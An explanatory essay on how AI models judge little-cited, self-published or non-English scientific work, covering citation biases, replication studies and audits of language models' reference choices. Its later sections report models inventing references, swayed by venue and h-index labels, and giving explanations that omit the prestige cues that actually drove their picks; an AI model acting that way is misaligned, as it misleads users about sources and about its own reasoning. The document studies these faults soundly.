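# How AI Models Should Judge Scientific Work from Outside the Mainstream Literature

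## The problem of judging scientific work that few people cite

Scientific work outside the mainstream literature is research that few other papers cite, that its authors published themselves, or that appeared mainly in a language or venue poorly covered by English-language indexes, which are searchable catalogues of papers such as Web of Science or MEDLINE. Some of this work is sound and some is worthless, and readers can't tell which by the usual shortcuts of looking for a well-known journal or many citations. Many people now ask an AI model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, whether such work is sound. An AI model of this kind is a program that learned to write by training on a very large body of text.

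Suppose a user with chronic back pain asks a model whether a certain kind of electrical stimulation works. She knows the method only from Russian-language sources: a dozen papers, nearly all from one institute, and a manual the inventor printed himself. Hardly anyone outside the institute cites any of it. The model could answer that no good evidence supports the method, or that a dozen clinical studies support it. It could defend either answer, but either could badly mislead her.

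### Two errors and who pays for them

If the method works and the model dismisses it, the user goes on hurting. The researchers lose too, because nobody tries to replicate (repeat with new data to see whether the result holds) work that everyone has been told to ignore. Sometimes the public suffers too. In January 2004, Chinese researchers reported that the H5N1 bird flu virus had infected pigs, which matters because some virologists trace earlier human pandemics, including that of 1918, to pigs. *Bird flu data languish in Chinese journals* (Cyranoski, 2004) reported that August that the papers, which were in Chinese, had gone largely unnoticed, including by the World Health Organization. The people who needed to evaluate the findings had not read them.

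If the model endorses the method and it does not work, the user wastes money on it and may put off a treatment that would have helped. She may also pass the advice on to others, who may trust it because it came from the model.

Developers will probably hear more complaints about a model's credulity than about its dismissiveness, because a user who tries a useless treatment may notice that it doesn't work, while one who never tries a good treatment has almost no chance of noticing the mistake. If developers respond by making the model more sceptical of all obscure work, it will accept less bad work but also dismiss more good work. To reduce both errors, the model must be able to tell good obscure work from bad.

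### Little cited, self-published, non-English

The word "obscure" covers at least three properties, and a work can have some of them without the others. These properties are easy to mistake for one in the Russian papers and the manual, which have several of them at once.

A paper can be self-published, rarely cited or written in a language other than English without being all three. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity is in German, but a journal published it and many papers cite it. OpenAI published its 2019 report on GPT-2, an early language model, on its own website, but the report is in English and thousands of papers cite it. Many articles in English-language journals have passed peer review but have almost no citations.

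A low citation count shows that few later authors used the work, which can happen because it is wrong or dull, or because they never came across it. Well-cited work also tends to gain more citations because it is already well cited, which is called the Matthew effect. Self-published work lacks the check of peer review, in which other researchers in the field read a paper and advise the editor whether to publish it. The most common form of self-publication today is the preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. The reader can still examine the argument and the data.

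Language is the weakest of the three as a sign of quality. Axios' *The science that isn't seen because it's not in English* (2021) reports that the ecologist Tatsuya Amano and 62 collaborators screened more than 419,000 peer-reviewed papers in 16 languages and found about 1,200 non-English studies that tested whether conservation measures work. Non-English papers also made up 47% of the journal articles that MEDLINE, the main medical index, took in for 1966, but only 10% by 2000, according to *Open access for the non-English-speaking world*. A Russian medical paper from the 1960s was therefore much less unusual than one from 2000, and a model should not treat them alike.

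The properties do tend to occur together, partly because of language. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) reports that 35.6% of some 75,500 documents on biodiversity conservation from 2014, found through Google Scholar, were not in English. In a sample of the Spanish ones, 48% had neither a title nor an abstract in English, so researchers using English keywords could not find them and could hardly cite them. Over half of these were journal articles, books or theses. Even an English title may not be enough. Four of the six peer-reviewed papers Amano had published in Japanese did not come up on Google Scholar under their English titles.

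Language can also bias peer review. *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that Haley Lepp and Daniel Scott Smith examined nearly 80,000 reviews from one large computer science conference and found signs that reviewers were biased against authors from countries where fewer people speak English. Some participants they interviewed described the quality of the English as a stand-in for the quality of the science. If that holds in other fields, a lack of peer-review approval is slightly weaker evidence against a Russian author's work than against an American's.

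### Degrees of belief

The evidence on obscure work seldom supports a yes or no answer to the question "Does it work?" A model can give a better answer by stating a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A set of credences is judged by its calibration, which is how closely the credences match how often the claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims that a model puts at 70% should be true.

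Calibration is necessary, but it is not enough to help a user judge a particular paper. Suppose one in ten claims from little-known papers is true. A model that gave every such claim a 10% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish the true claims from the false ones. That 10% is a base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. The model should start from the base rate and then assess the particular claim, because otherwise it will dismiss the true claims along with the rest.

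To get further it needs evidence about the particular claim, and a measure of how strong that evidence is. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should change nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. Bayes' rule then gives the new credence, most simply in terms of odds (a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4):

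posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are what to believe after seeing the evidence.

In *Do certain countries produce only positive results?*, Vickers, Harland and colleagues collected abstracts of controlled trials that MEDLINE had indexed between 1966 and 1995. Among trials of treatments other than acupuncture, 75% of those published in England found the treatment better than the control, compared with 97% of those published in Russia and the USSR. None of the Russian or Soviet trials found a treatment ineffective.

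If half the treatments tested in each country worked, and every one that worked got a positive trial, then one positive English trial should raise a reader's credence that a treatment works from 50% to 67%. One positive Russian trial should raise it only to about 52%. Of 100 English trials, the 75 positive ones would be for all 50 working treatments and 25 of the 50 useless ones. A positive result would therefore be twice as likely for a treatment that works, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Of 100 Russian trials, the 97 positive ones would be for all 50 working treatments and 47 of the 50 useless ones, which is a ratio of 50/47, or about 1.06. It would take about eleven independent positive Russian trials to match one positive English trial, and a dozen papers from one institute are not independent.

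The result depends heavily on the assumed half. If Soviet researchers mostly tested treatments that they already had good reason to trust, a 97% success rate would be no cause for alarm. Vickers and colleagues offered publication bias, the habit of publishing favourable results and not the others, only as a possible explanation. Even on the unflattering assumption, the ratio stays above 1, so a positive Russian trial is still evidence for the treatment, though very weak. A model that becomes less confident in the treatment after reading such a trial has made a mistake, unless it has also learned something else.

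The same reasoning applies to citations. If English-speaking researchers could not have found a paper, they would not have cited it whether it was right or wrong, so its low citation count has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence either way. A full procedure also has to choose the base rate and account for papers that share authors, data or funding.

### What the training data contained

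Developers choose the text a model is trained on, but most do not publish its mix of languages. To estimate that mix, Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had several downloadable models generate 100,000 passages each with no prompt and counted the languages. They assumed that the output mirrors the training text. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish figures, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80).

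Russian made up 9.8% of the researchers' sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, second only to English. Its estimated share of the training text was 0.4% for Llama 3.1, 0.6% for Qwen 3 and 1.3% for Gemma 3. Such models were still trained on a lot of Russian, since half a percent of six trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) is 30 billion. These figures don't show how much of it was Russian science, and nobody outside the companies can say for the leading closed models.

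Developers sometimes deliberately exclude non-English work from training data and document doing so. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes gathering 238 million academic PDFs. The developers used a language detector to keep only the English documents, then filtered again for any others it had missed. They also filtered their web pages for English. This is sensible for a mainly English model, but the resulting model will have little or nothing on a method described only in Russian, and "I have no record of this" can easily become "there is no evidence for this" in its answers.

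### What the search retrieves

Search can fill that gap. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents related to the question, and the model uses and cites them in its answer, so the answer depends on which documents the search can reach.

Some catalogues include few papers in languages other than English. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, found that over 96% of the papers in Web of Science are in English, compared with 75% in OpenAlex, a free index launched in 2022. After checking thousands of articles by hand, they also estimated that OpenAlex labels about 4 million Russian papers as English, so a model that filters for Russian will miss them.

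A model must also choose which languages to search in. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions whose clues lie in different languages. To answer one of them, the model must identify a town through a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. The ten models tested averaged between 33.8% and 69.7% correct, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring highest. In about two thirds of the classifiable failures, the model had not searched in all the languages it needed. Sticking to English or the user's own language explained only 5.8%. Far more often, the model switched languages but picked the wrong one or stopped too soon. These questions are deliberately hard puzzles about places and people, and the back-pain user makes the search easier by mentioning that the papers are in Russian. A user who gives only an English name for the method doesn't tell the model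 which other language to try.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, isolated the effect of language more cleanly by having a model translate a fixed set of supporting documents for 830 English questions, keeping the facts the same. When each question's evidence was in a single assigned language, usually not English, the best system's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3%, even though it searched more, about 35 times per question instead of 29.

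### How the model weighs what it has read

Lu and colleagues then skipped the search and gave three smaller models all the documents they needed. Accuracy rose sharply, which shows that finding the evidence is the bigger obstacle. The models still scored 5 to 13 percentage points lower with the translated documents than with the originals. Some of that gap may come from flaws in the translations, and Russian was not among the languages. The calibration results are more worrying for anyone who wants a credence. In the tests with search, the best system's accuracy fell, and its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 11.9% to 19.4%.

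Older tools could misread papers that weren't in English. In *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too*, Ebrahimi and Church (2024) looked up a Japanese paper about ants and aphids in a citrus orchard on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. The site's one-line summary, generated by an English-only model, described a five-year-old boy with Down's syndrome and encephalitis. Current models read Japanese and Russian far better.

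A model that reads papers better does not necessarily give them the weight they deserve. When Lu and colleagues skipped the search, they gave models only documents that supported the correct answer, so the models did not have to judge whether a source was good. The back-pain question requires that judgment. A model might understand a Russian trial perfectly and still mark it down for its authority metadata (its authors, affiliation, venue and citation count). Researchers can test for this by changing only those facts and measuring the flip rate, the share of the model's choices that change as a result. They can also test for a language preference by presenting the same content in different languages and checking whether the model favours one version.

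## What citation counts say about whether a finding is reliable

A citation shows that one author mentioned another's work. The citing author may have built on the work, disputed it or copied the reference from someone else's list, and a citation count adds all of these together. The count therefore measures attention, and it measures reliability only to the extent that true findings get more attention.

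### How papers collect citations

Authors cite good work, but they also cite for other reasons. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) lists earlier findings that citation counts vary with the length of a paper's title, the size of the author's social network and whether the author posted a preprint. Papers on fashionable topics also tend to get more citations, as do papers by researchers who are already highly cited.

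That last tendency is part of the Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton named in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about the rich getting richer. An author looking for papers to cite will usually find well-cited ones first, because they appear in other papers' reference lists and because Google Scholar ranks results partly by citations. Each time an author cites one of these papers, the next author becomes a little more likely to find it.

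Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and every new citing author picks one of the two with a probability proportional to its current count. When the papers have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. In about half of all cases, one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other, purely through early luck. Real authors don't choose by count alone, so this model overstates the effect, but a threefold difference in citations is still weak evidence of a difference in quality.

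Authors also use work without citing it. *Does evaluative scientometrics lose its main focus on scientific quality* describes studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which MacRoberts and MacRoberts checked whether scientists cite the publications that influenced them. It reports that scientists used some publications but rarely or never cited them, and cited others mainly through secondary sources. A treatment manual could be an extreme case, since the clinicians who use it may never write a paper.

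Authors may misdescribe the papers they cite. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, analysed about 13 million pairs of sentences to measure how faithfully authors report the work they cite. Authors were more faithful to papers that were recent, easy to access and close to their own topic. A Soviet medical paper is none of these for most English-speaking researchers, so even the few who cite it may misdescribe it.

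### Do findings that replicate get more citations?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 published experiments that research teams had repeated in three large projects: 41 from leading psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A finding counted as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. Half of the findings replicated. The papers whose findings did not replicate had, on average, 153 more citations on Google Scholar than the papers whose findings did, or about 16 more per year.

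The press release said that papers that fail to replicate are cited "153 times more", which is a very different claim. Gelman (2024) pointed out the mistake in a blog post also called *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. He also agreed with a reader, Carol Ting, that one replication is not enough to label a paper replicable or not, because a replication can fail by chance. This criticism of the labels is fair, but random mislabelling would normally shrink a real gap rather than create one. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also used the size of the replicated effect relative to the original, which avoids the yes-or-no label. Papers whose effect replicated at full size had about 85 fewer citations than those whose effect fell to zero, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

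A commenter on Gelman's post wondered whether the replicators had picked papers that were both famous and doubtful, which could produce the gap by itself. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose these three projects partly to avoid that problem, because the projects selected papers by journal and period instead of letting researchers choose their favourite targets.

The result depends on which papers are included. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that in the psychology project alone, the gap is small and not significant. Ruben Arslan's *Revised* (2019) analyzed 99 papers from that project and found that the ones that replicated had only 0.4% more citations. The margin of error runs from about a third fewer citations to about 50% more.

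Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Suppose a journal accepts any paper that is either very convincing or very interesting. All the dull papers it prints will be convincing, but some of the interesting ones won't be. This will happen even if interesting submissions are just as sound as dull ones. Interesting papers attract citations, so the journal's most-cited papers will be less reliable on average. But a self-published manual's lack of citations is no reason to trust it more, because no editor selected it.

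Dougherty and Horne looked at much larger samples, including 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience that a program had already searched for statistical errors by recalculating results from the numbers in the text. About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result was statistically significant. These articles averaged 52 citations, against 47 for the rest, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for factors such as journal and year.

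They also examined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 (42%) had succeeded. When they looked at citations alone, well-cited papers were very slightly more likely to replicate. They estimate that a tenfold increase in citations would raise the chance of success from 42% to about 46%, with a plausible range of 34% to 58%. A citation count is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a psychology finding will replicate. The evidence that well-cited findings are *less* reliable is also weak, since it comes mostly from 80 papers in prestigious journals.

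Researchers mostly keep citing findings that have failed to replicate, so citation counts do not become much more informative over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology articles and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9%, which was not distinguishable from zero. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* also found little change after 95 replications. The best evidence for a decline comes from Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, who studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average drop of 14%. Even a drop of that size would leave a heavily cited paper heavily cited.

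### What the SCORE programme adds

SCORE was a research programme on the credibility of social science, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Its replication teams reported their results in April 2026 in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues). They tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the usual standard of a significant effect in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones.

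Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics (24 papers) to 63% in education (13 papers), but with so few papers, the difference could easily be chance. The definition of success mattered more, with the share of papers that replicated ranging from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions.

Tyner and colleagues found that a positive finding in a well-known social science journal has roughly even odds of replicating, so a model that treats such a finding as established because it appeared in a good journal is overconfident. They did not test whether citations predicted replication.

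In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared how well claims held up to retesting and reanalysis with other possible signs of credibility, and found a typical correlation of only 0.08. Human forecasters did better. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of them predicted replication results with up to 76% and 78% accuracy, while none of three automated methods was consistently effective.

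### Papers that gain recognition late

Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, in German, in the journal of a natural history society in Brno. Biologists took little notice until 1900. Researchers who study citations call such a paper a sleeping beauty, and people who promote a neglected theory often compare the theory to one.

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, and that very few articles become highly cited after the first several years. The neglect of Mendel's work therefore does little to support any other neglected paper, since a paper that deserved neglect would have been ignored too.

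A neglected paper can be correct without becoming famous. A study of how one fertiliser affects beet yields in one district may be sound and interest almost nobody. To become a "sleeping beauty" (widely cited after years of neglect), a paper must also matter to later researchers, and one of them must find it. Counting sleeping beauties misses sound papers that don't meet those conditions, so it doesn't measure how many neglected papers are correct.

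Researchers also don't usually go back and check neglected papers. The simulations in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* treat a finding as a candidate for replication mainly if it is in the top tenth by citations. Prioritizing highly cited findings is a sensible way to spend limited time and money, but it means a little-cited paper will usually have no replication, whether it is right or wrong.

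### Citations that databases miss

For work in languages other than English, some of the missing citations exist but no database has counted them. A database counts a citation only if it has indexed the citing paper and matched the reference to the right record. Suppose 60 Russian papers and two English papers cite a Russian trial. An index that covers both English papers but only three of the Russian ones will show five citations instead of 62.

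A paper's citation count depends on which database the reader uses. OpenAlex covers far more non-English work than Web of Science, so a Russian paper may have few citations in Web of Science but a moderate number in OpenAlex. Citations can also be lost when a name has several spellings. Western authors have spelled the Russian mathematician Chebyshev's name as Tchebycheff and Tschebyscheff, among other versions, and a database may not recognise that these are the same person.

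Studies of citations may not cover every citing paper. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked whether later papers acknowledged failed replications, they could use only 83% of the citing papers. The rest were not in English, were not accessible or did not cite the original study in the text.

An undercount can also lead to a real shortage of citations. If a search engine ranks papers partly by citations, a paper with a low recorded count appears lower in the results, where fewer authors will see and cite it. A model can partly correct for the undercount by checking a national index, such as Russia's eLibrary or China's CNKI, before it tells a user that nobody cites a paper.

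### What a high count and a low count mean in different fields

The best evidence for trusting highly cited findings comes from clinical medicine. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) found 89 studies of medical treatments with more than 2,000 citations each. Only 24 had a suitable replication, usually a larger study or an analysis that pooled several, but the replication supported the original finding in 20 of those 24 cases. The average effect in the replications was about as large as in the original studies. An earlier study of highly cited clinical papers from 1990 to 2003 found that 44% replicated, 16% were contradicted, 16% had exaggerated the effect and 24% remained untested.

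Citations may not explain the better result. Most of the 89 studies were randomised trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and da Costa and colleagues had no group of little-cited trials to compare them with. In psychiatry, a similar study of highly cited research from 2000 to 2002 found that as many results were contradicted as replicated (19% each). In medicine, a high count is a good reason to look for a replication, but there may not be one. Nearly three quarters of the studies da Costa and colleagues examined lacked a suitable replication.

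Citations are somewhat related to what experts consider good research. *What is the impact of a research publication?* (Fazel and Wolf, 2017) describes a comparison of 15 measures of impact with expert ratings from Britain's 2014 research assessment. In psychiatry, clinical psychology and neurology, most of the correlations were weak to moderate. But experts may value originality and importance as well as soundness, so a good rating does not necessarily mean that a finding is likely to be true.

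Finance research offers evidence about signs of reliability other than citations. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents reanalyse 324 papers, trying many defensible ways of analysing the data for each. On average, only 25% of these analyses supported the published claim. This share was about 8 percentage points higher for claims in top journals than for those in journals outside the main rankings. The agents were also 46 percentage points more likely to reproduce a paper's main estimate when they could find its data or code. Readers can check for data and code just as easily in an uncited paper.

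None of these studies covers physics, engineering or mathematics, and none measures how often uncited or self-published findings replicate. The closest evidence is Dougherty and Horne's finding that little-cited psychology articles contain errors at about the same rate as well-cited ones, but those articles had all passed peer review.

A finding with few citations has probably had few independent tests. Whether the low count is also evidence against the finding depends on who had the chance to test it. If a 1995 trial in a leading English-language journal reported a promising treatment for back pain and was cited only three times in thirty years, many researchers saw it and had reason to follow it up, so the lack of citations is some evidence against the finding.

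If other Russian institutes ignored the Russian stimulation method, that would mean more than if English-speaking researchers did, because Russian doctors could read the papers and had patients with back pain. Searching Russian sources for independent studies would therefore be much more informative for the user than checking the Web of Science citation count.

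## How language models respond to citations, venues and author names

A paper's fame can influence a model even if the model never sees its citation count. Thousands of authors mention a heavily cited paper, so its title appears thousands of times in training data that includes their papers. The title of a Russian clinical paper may appear once or never. A model also sees signs of fame directly when a search engine returns results with journals, authors and citation counts.

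### References produced from memory

The simplest test is to ask a model for references without letting it search. Algaba, Holst and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025). They gave it the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper had.

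About 43% of the 274,951 references GPT-4o suggested matched a real publication. Of the real ones, about 90% were in the top tenth of their field and year by citations, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the references the human authors chose. Fewer than 9% came from the paper's own reference list, so GPT-4o was not just reproducing memorised lists. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked models to fill them in. Those models also favoured highly cited work more than human authors did.

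This is partly because a model learns a paper's exact title and authors only if they appear often enough in the training text, so the references it gets right will mostly be to famous papers. Algaba's team tried to allow for this by comparing GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most-cited ones from each paper's own list. GPT-4o's references still had more citations.

Some models newer than GPT-4o invent far fewer references, but they still favour famous papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share with no confirmed match ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but the real papers it named were also more famous, with a median of 1,036 citations instead of 743. The median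 paper in those fields has between 50 and 100 citations. Haiku 4.5 invented more references than its predecessor and named less famous papers. Both changes are what one would expect if models cite most accurately when they stick to papers that appeared often in their training data.

These figures overstate how often the models invent references. More than half of the unmatched references (58.3%) closely resembled a real paper and probably had a detail wrong. Real papers missing from all three databases also count as invented, which is a particular problem for Russian work.

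Naser found that a reference was real 95.6% of the time if at least three models cited it, but only 16.5% of the time if just one did. Requiring agreement between models is a good way to catch invented references, but it would also exclude any real paper that only one model cited.

Searching the web and checking links help models give accurate references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems with web search and found that 3% to 13% of the links they gave led to pages that had apparently never existed. When three models could use a tool that checks links, fewer than 1% of their final links were dead. Search alone may not be enough, since *GhostCite* (2026) found that search made no consistent difference to how many references 13 models got wrong.

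A reference can also be real but out of date. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models tended to cite older papers than human authors did, especially when citing work that contrasted with the point being made. For GPT-5.1, the gap in those cases was 2.8 years. A user who asks a model whether anyone has challenged a finding may therefore not hear about the most recent challenge.

### Choosing papers with the labels hidden

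Even when links are checked, a model still chooses which real papers to cite. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, with nearly every sign of prestige removed. They took 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a large one, and showed models random sets of 30. Each paper kept its title and abstract but had invented authors, a random year, and no venue or citation count. The model then wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten of the 30.

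The eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, largely favoured the same papers. The twelve most popular papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with 15.6% if the models had picked at random. Rewording all the titles and abstracts barely changed GPT-5 mini's preferences, so it was not matching remembered phrases, although it may have recognised some papers from their ideas. The models tended to favour papers about core methods and theory over applied ones, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D.

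Eight experts together did 53 of the same tasks as the models and showed no detectable shared preference. Their choices are a poor standard for judging the models' choices, because they look random and one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks. The models may have correctly favored papers that suited a review better.

A second opinion from another company's model is not independent, which matters more for the user with back pain. Alemohammad and colleagues looked for the mixture of models that would spread citations most evenly, and the best one still had about 55% of the average single model's excess concentration. All 120 papers in the experiment had between 50 and 500 citations, so it doesn't show how models treat papers with almost no citations.

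The invented author names had a small effect. Names and years together explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences and under 3% in GPT-4.1 mini's. Most of this came from the surnames, but the researchers found no pattern in which surnames helped.

### Changing only the labels

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) kept each paper's title and abstract but changed its authority metadata. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and matched each question with ten real papers. They gave the model each paper's abstract, venue, year and citation count, along with its authors' universities and h-indices, and asked it to recommend one paper. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

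The researchers repeated each request with two kinds of false labels. In the swap, they exchanged the metadata of prominent and obscure papers. For example, they changed the labels on a sentiment analysis paper from 767 citations and a leading conference to 60 citations and a minor venue, and made the opposite change to an obscure paper on the same topic. In the inflation test, they gave a middling paper elite labels. One such paper's citations rose from 22 to 110, and its top author's h-index rose from 4 to 77. The order of the papers never changed.

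Five of the eight were small models that anyone can download, and the other three were leading commercial models. Each answered under three instructions, giving 17,898 usable answers. The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations, and the inflation changed 21.7%.

| Model | Flip rate after swap | Flip rate after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
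| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |

These rates average over all three instructions, two of which told the model to ignore prestige. With the neutral instruction, the swap changed 44.2% of recommendations. In the first three rows, which are the most relevant to someone using a commercial assistant, it changed roughly a quarter of recommendations. The commercial models answered without first reasoning at length, which might have made the effect larger or smaller.

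To find out which labels mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which the model chose among ten copies of the same paper with different labels. From 15,000 runs they estimated the relative weight of five signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Prestige of the venue | 0.35 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.29 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.19 |
| Citation count | 0.14 |
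| Prestige of the authors' institutions | 0.03 |

The weights are set to add up to 1, so they show only how much each signal mattered relative to the others. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, the five signals together scored only 0.033 at predicting which copy a model would choose. The copies were otherwise identical, so most of the choices must have depended on something else, such as position in the list or chance. The pilot also used only three small models, and the commercial models may rank the signals differently.

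### How many of the flips are noise

A model's answers are partly random, so it may recommend different papers when given the same request twice. Jinadu's team left this randomness at its default setting and ran each request once, so some of the 39.2% would have flipped even if the lists had stayed the same. Their appendices report no test that repeated the original lists unchanged.

The flips in the inflation test include random ones as well as any that the labels caused, so their rate is a rough upper limit on this noise. Unless inflated labels somehow made the models more consistent, noise can explain at most about 12 of gpt-5.4's 22 percentage points, and at most about 22 of the 39 points overall.

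There is also direct evidence that the labels had an effect, since random variation alone would not systematically move recommendations away from prominent papers. Top-tier papers received 52.1% of recommendations with their own labels and 32.5% after the swap, while the lowest tier's share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. The labels must therefore have changed at least 19.6% of the recommendations, and at most 39.2%, the reported flip rate.

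One result seems to contradict this. Only 40.9% of the flips in the swap went to a paper with a higher authority score, although a model that followed prestige should have moved up more often than down. The way the researchers compared the scores may explain this. Suppose a model switches from a famous paper that has lost its labels to a middling paper that has kept its own. The middling paper scores lower than the famous one did before the swap, but higher than it does afterwards. The study doesn't make clear which comparison it uses. Middling papers gained about 8 points in the swap, so moves like this were probably common.

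The inflation results are harder to interpret. In that test, 68.2% of the flips went towards higher authority, but the models chose inflated papers only slightly more often than chance (27.1% against 25.6%). Gpt-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them less often than chance, at 23.6%. Inflated labels may still have made these two models more likely to choose a paper, because mid-tier papers made up 30% of the lists but got only 20.8% of the recommendations under their true labels.

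The swap is better evidence than the inflation test, whose figures are also inconsistent. Mid-tier papers as a whole received 22.8% of the recommendations in the inflation test, but the inflated papers, supposedly all mid-tier, received 27.1%. If each list had one inflated paper among ten, as the text implies, chance would be 10%, not 25.6%.

### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The milder of the two corrective instructions was to judge only technical contribution, methods and relevance, and to disregard author fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. It lowered the average flip rate from 44.2% to 41.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The stronger instruction was also to disregard venues and to judge only by the abstract. It lowered the rate to 31.4%.

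With the milder instruction, the flip rates of all three commercial models rose by 2.4 to 4.8 points. None of these increases is convincing alone, but together they are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). The milder instruction didn't mention venues, the strongest signal in the pilot. The models may therefore have relied on venues more once they had to disregard the other signals, though nobody has tested this explanation.

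Jinadu and colleagues also counted how many of the models' explanations for their choices mentioned authority. The stronger instruction cut the share from 31.6% to 7.6%, a fall of three quarters, while flips fell by less than a third. The researchers call this a "say-do gap". A user who reads a model's explanation to check whether prestige influenced the choice will often miss the influence. GPT-5.4, for example, mentioned authority in only 8.3% of its explanations.

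The comparison probably makes the gap look bigger than it is. Both corrective instructions also told the models to justify their choice by technical merit or research content, so fewer mentions of authority may only show that the models followed directions about what to write. An instruction to ignore prestige also won't remove random flips. If 15 percentage points of the flip rate were random, the flips due to labels would have fallen by nearly half, from about 29% to 16%.

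Models behave similarly when they act as peer reviewers. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), researchers changed the author names and affiliations on machine-learning papers and had nine models review them. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prestige over merit* that some biases hardly showed in the final ratings but were visible in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating.

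### Does the university or the journal matter more?

Howell and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, by having it act as editor and reviewer for ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading journal. They attached 40 invented author names to each paper and placed each author at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. This produced 402,500 responses.

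The prestige of an author's university affected scores more than the gender or race suggested by the author's name, but the effect was small. Authors at little-known universities received quality scores about 1.0% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer" than authors at famous ones, and the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. Gender and race changed scores by 0.3% or less on average, although women did worse relative to men at little-known universities than at famous ones.

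The reviewer's rejection rate was 1.7 points higher for papers with no author line than for papers with a named author, a larger effect than the half-point penalty for a little-known university. Missing credentials may hurt a paper more than weak ones, which would disadvantage self-published work. However, the anonymous papers accounted for only 500 responses to each question, and having no named author is different from having an author with no university.

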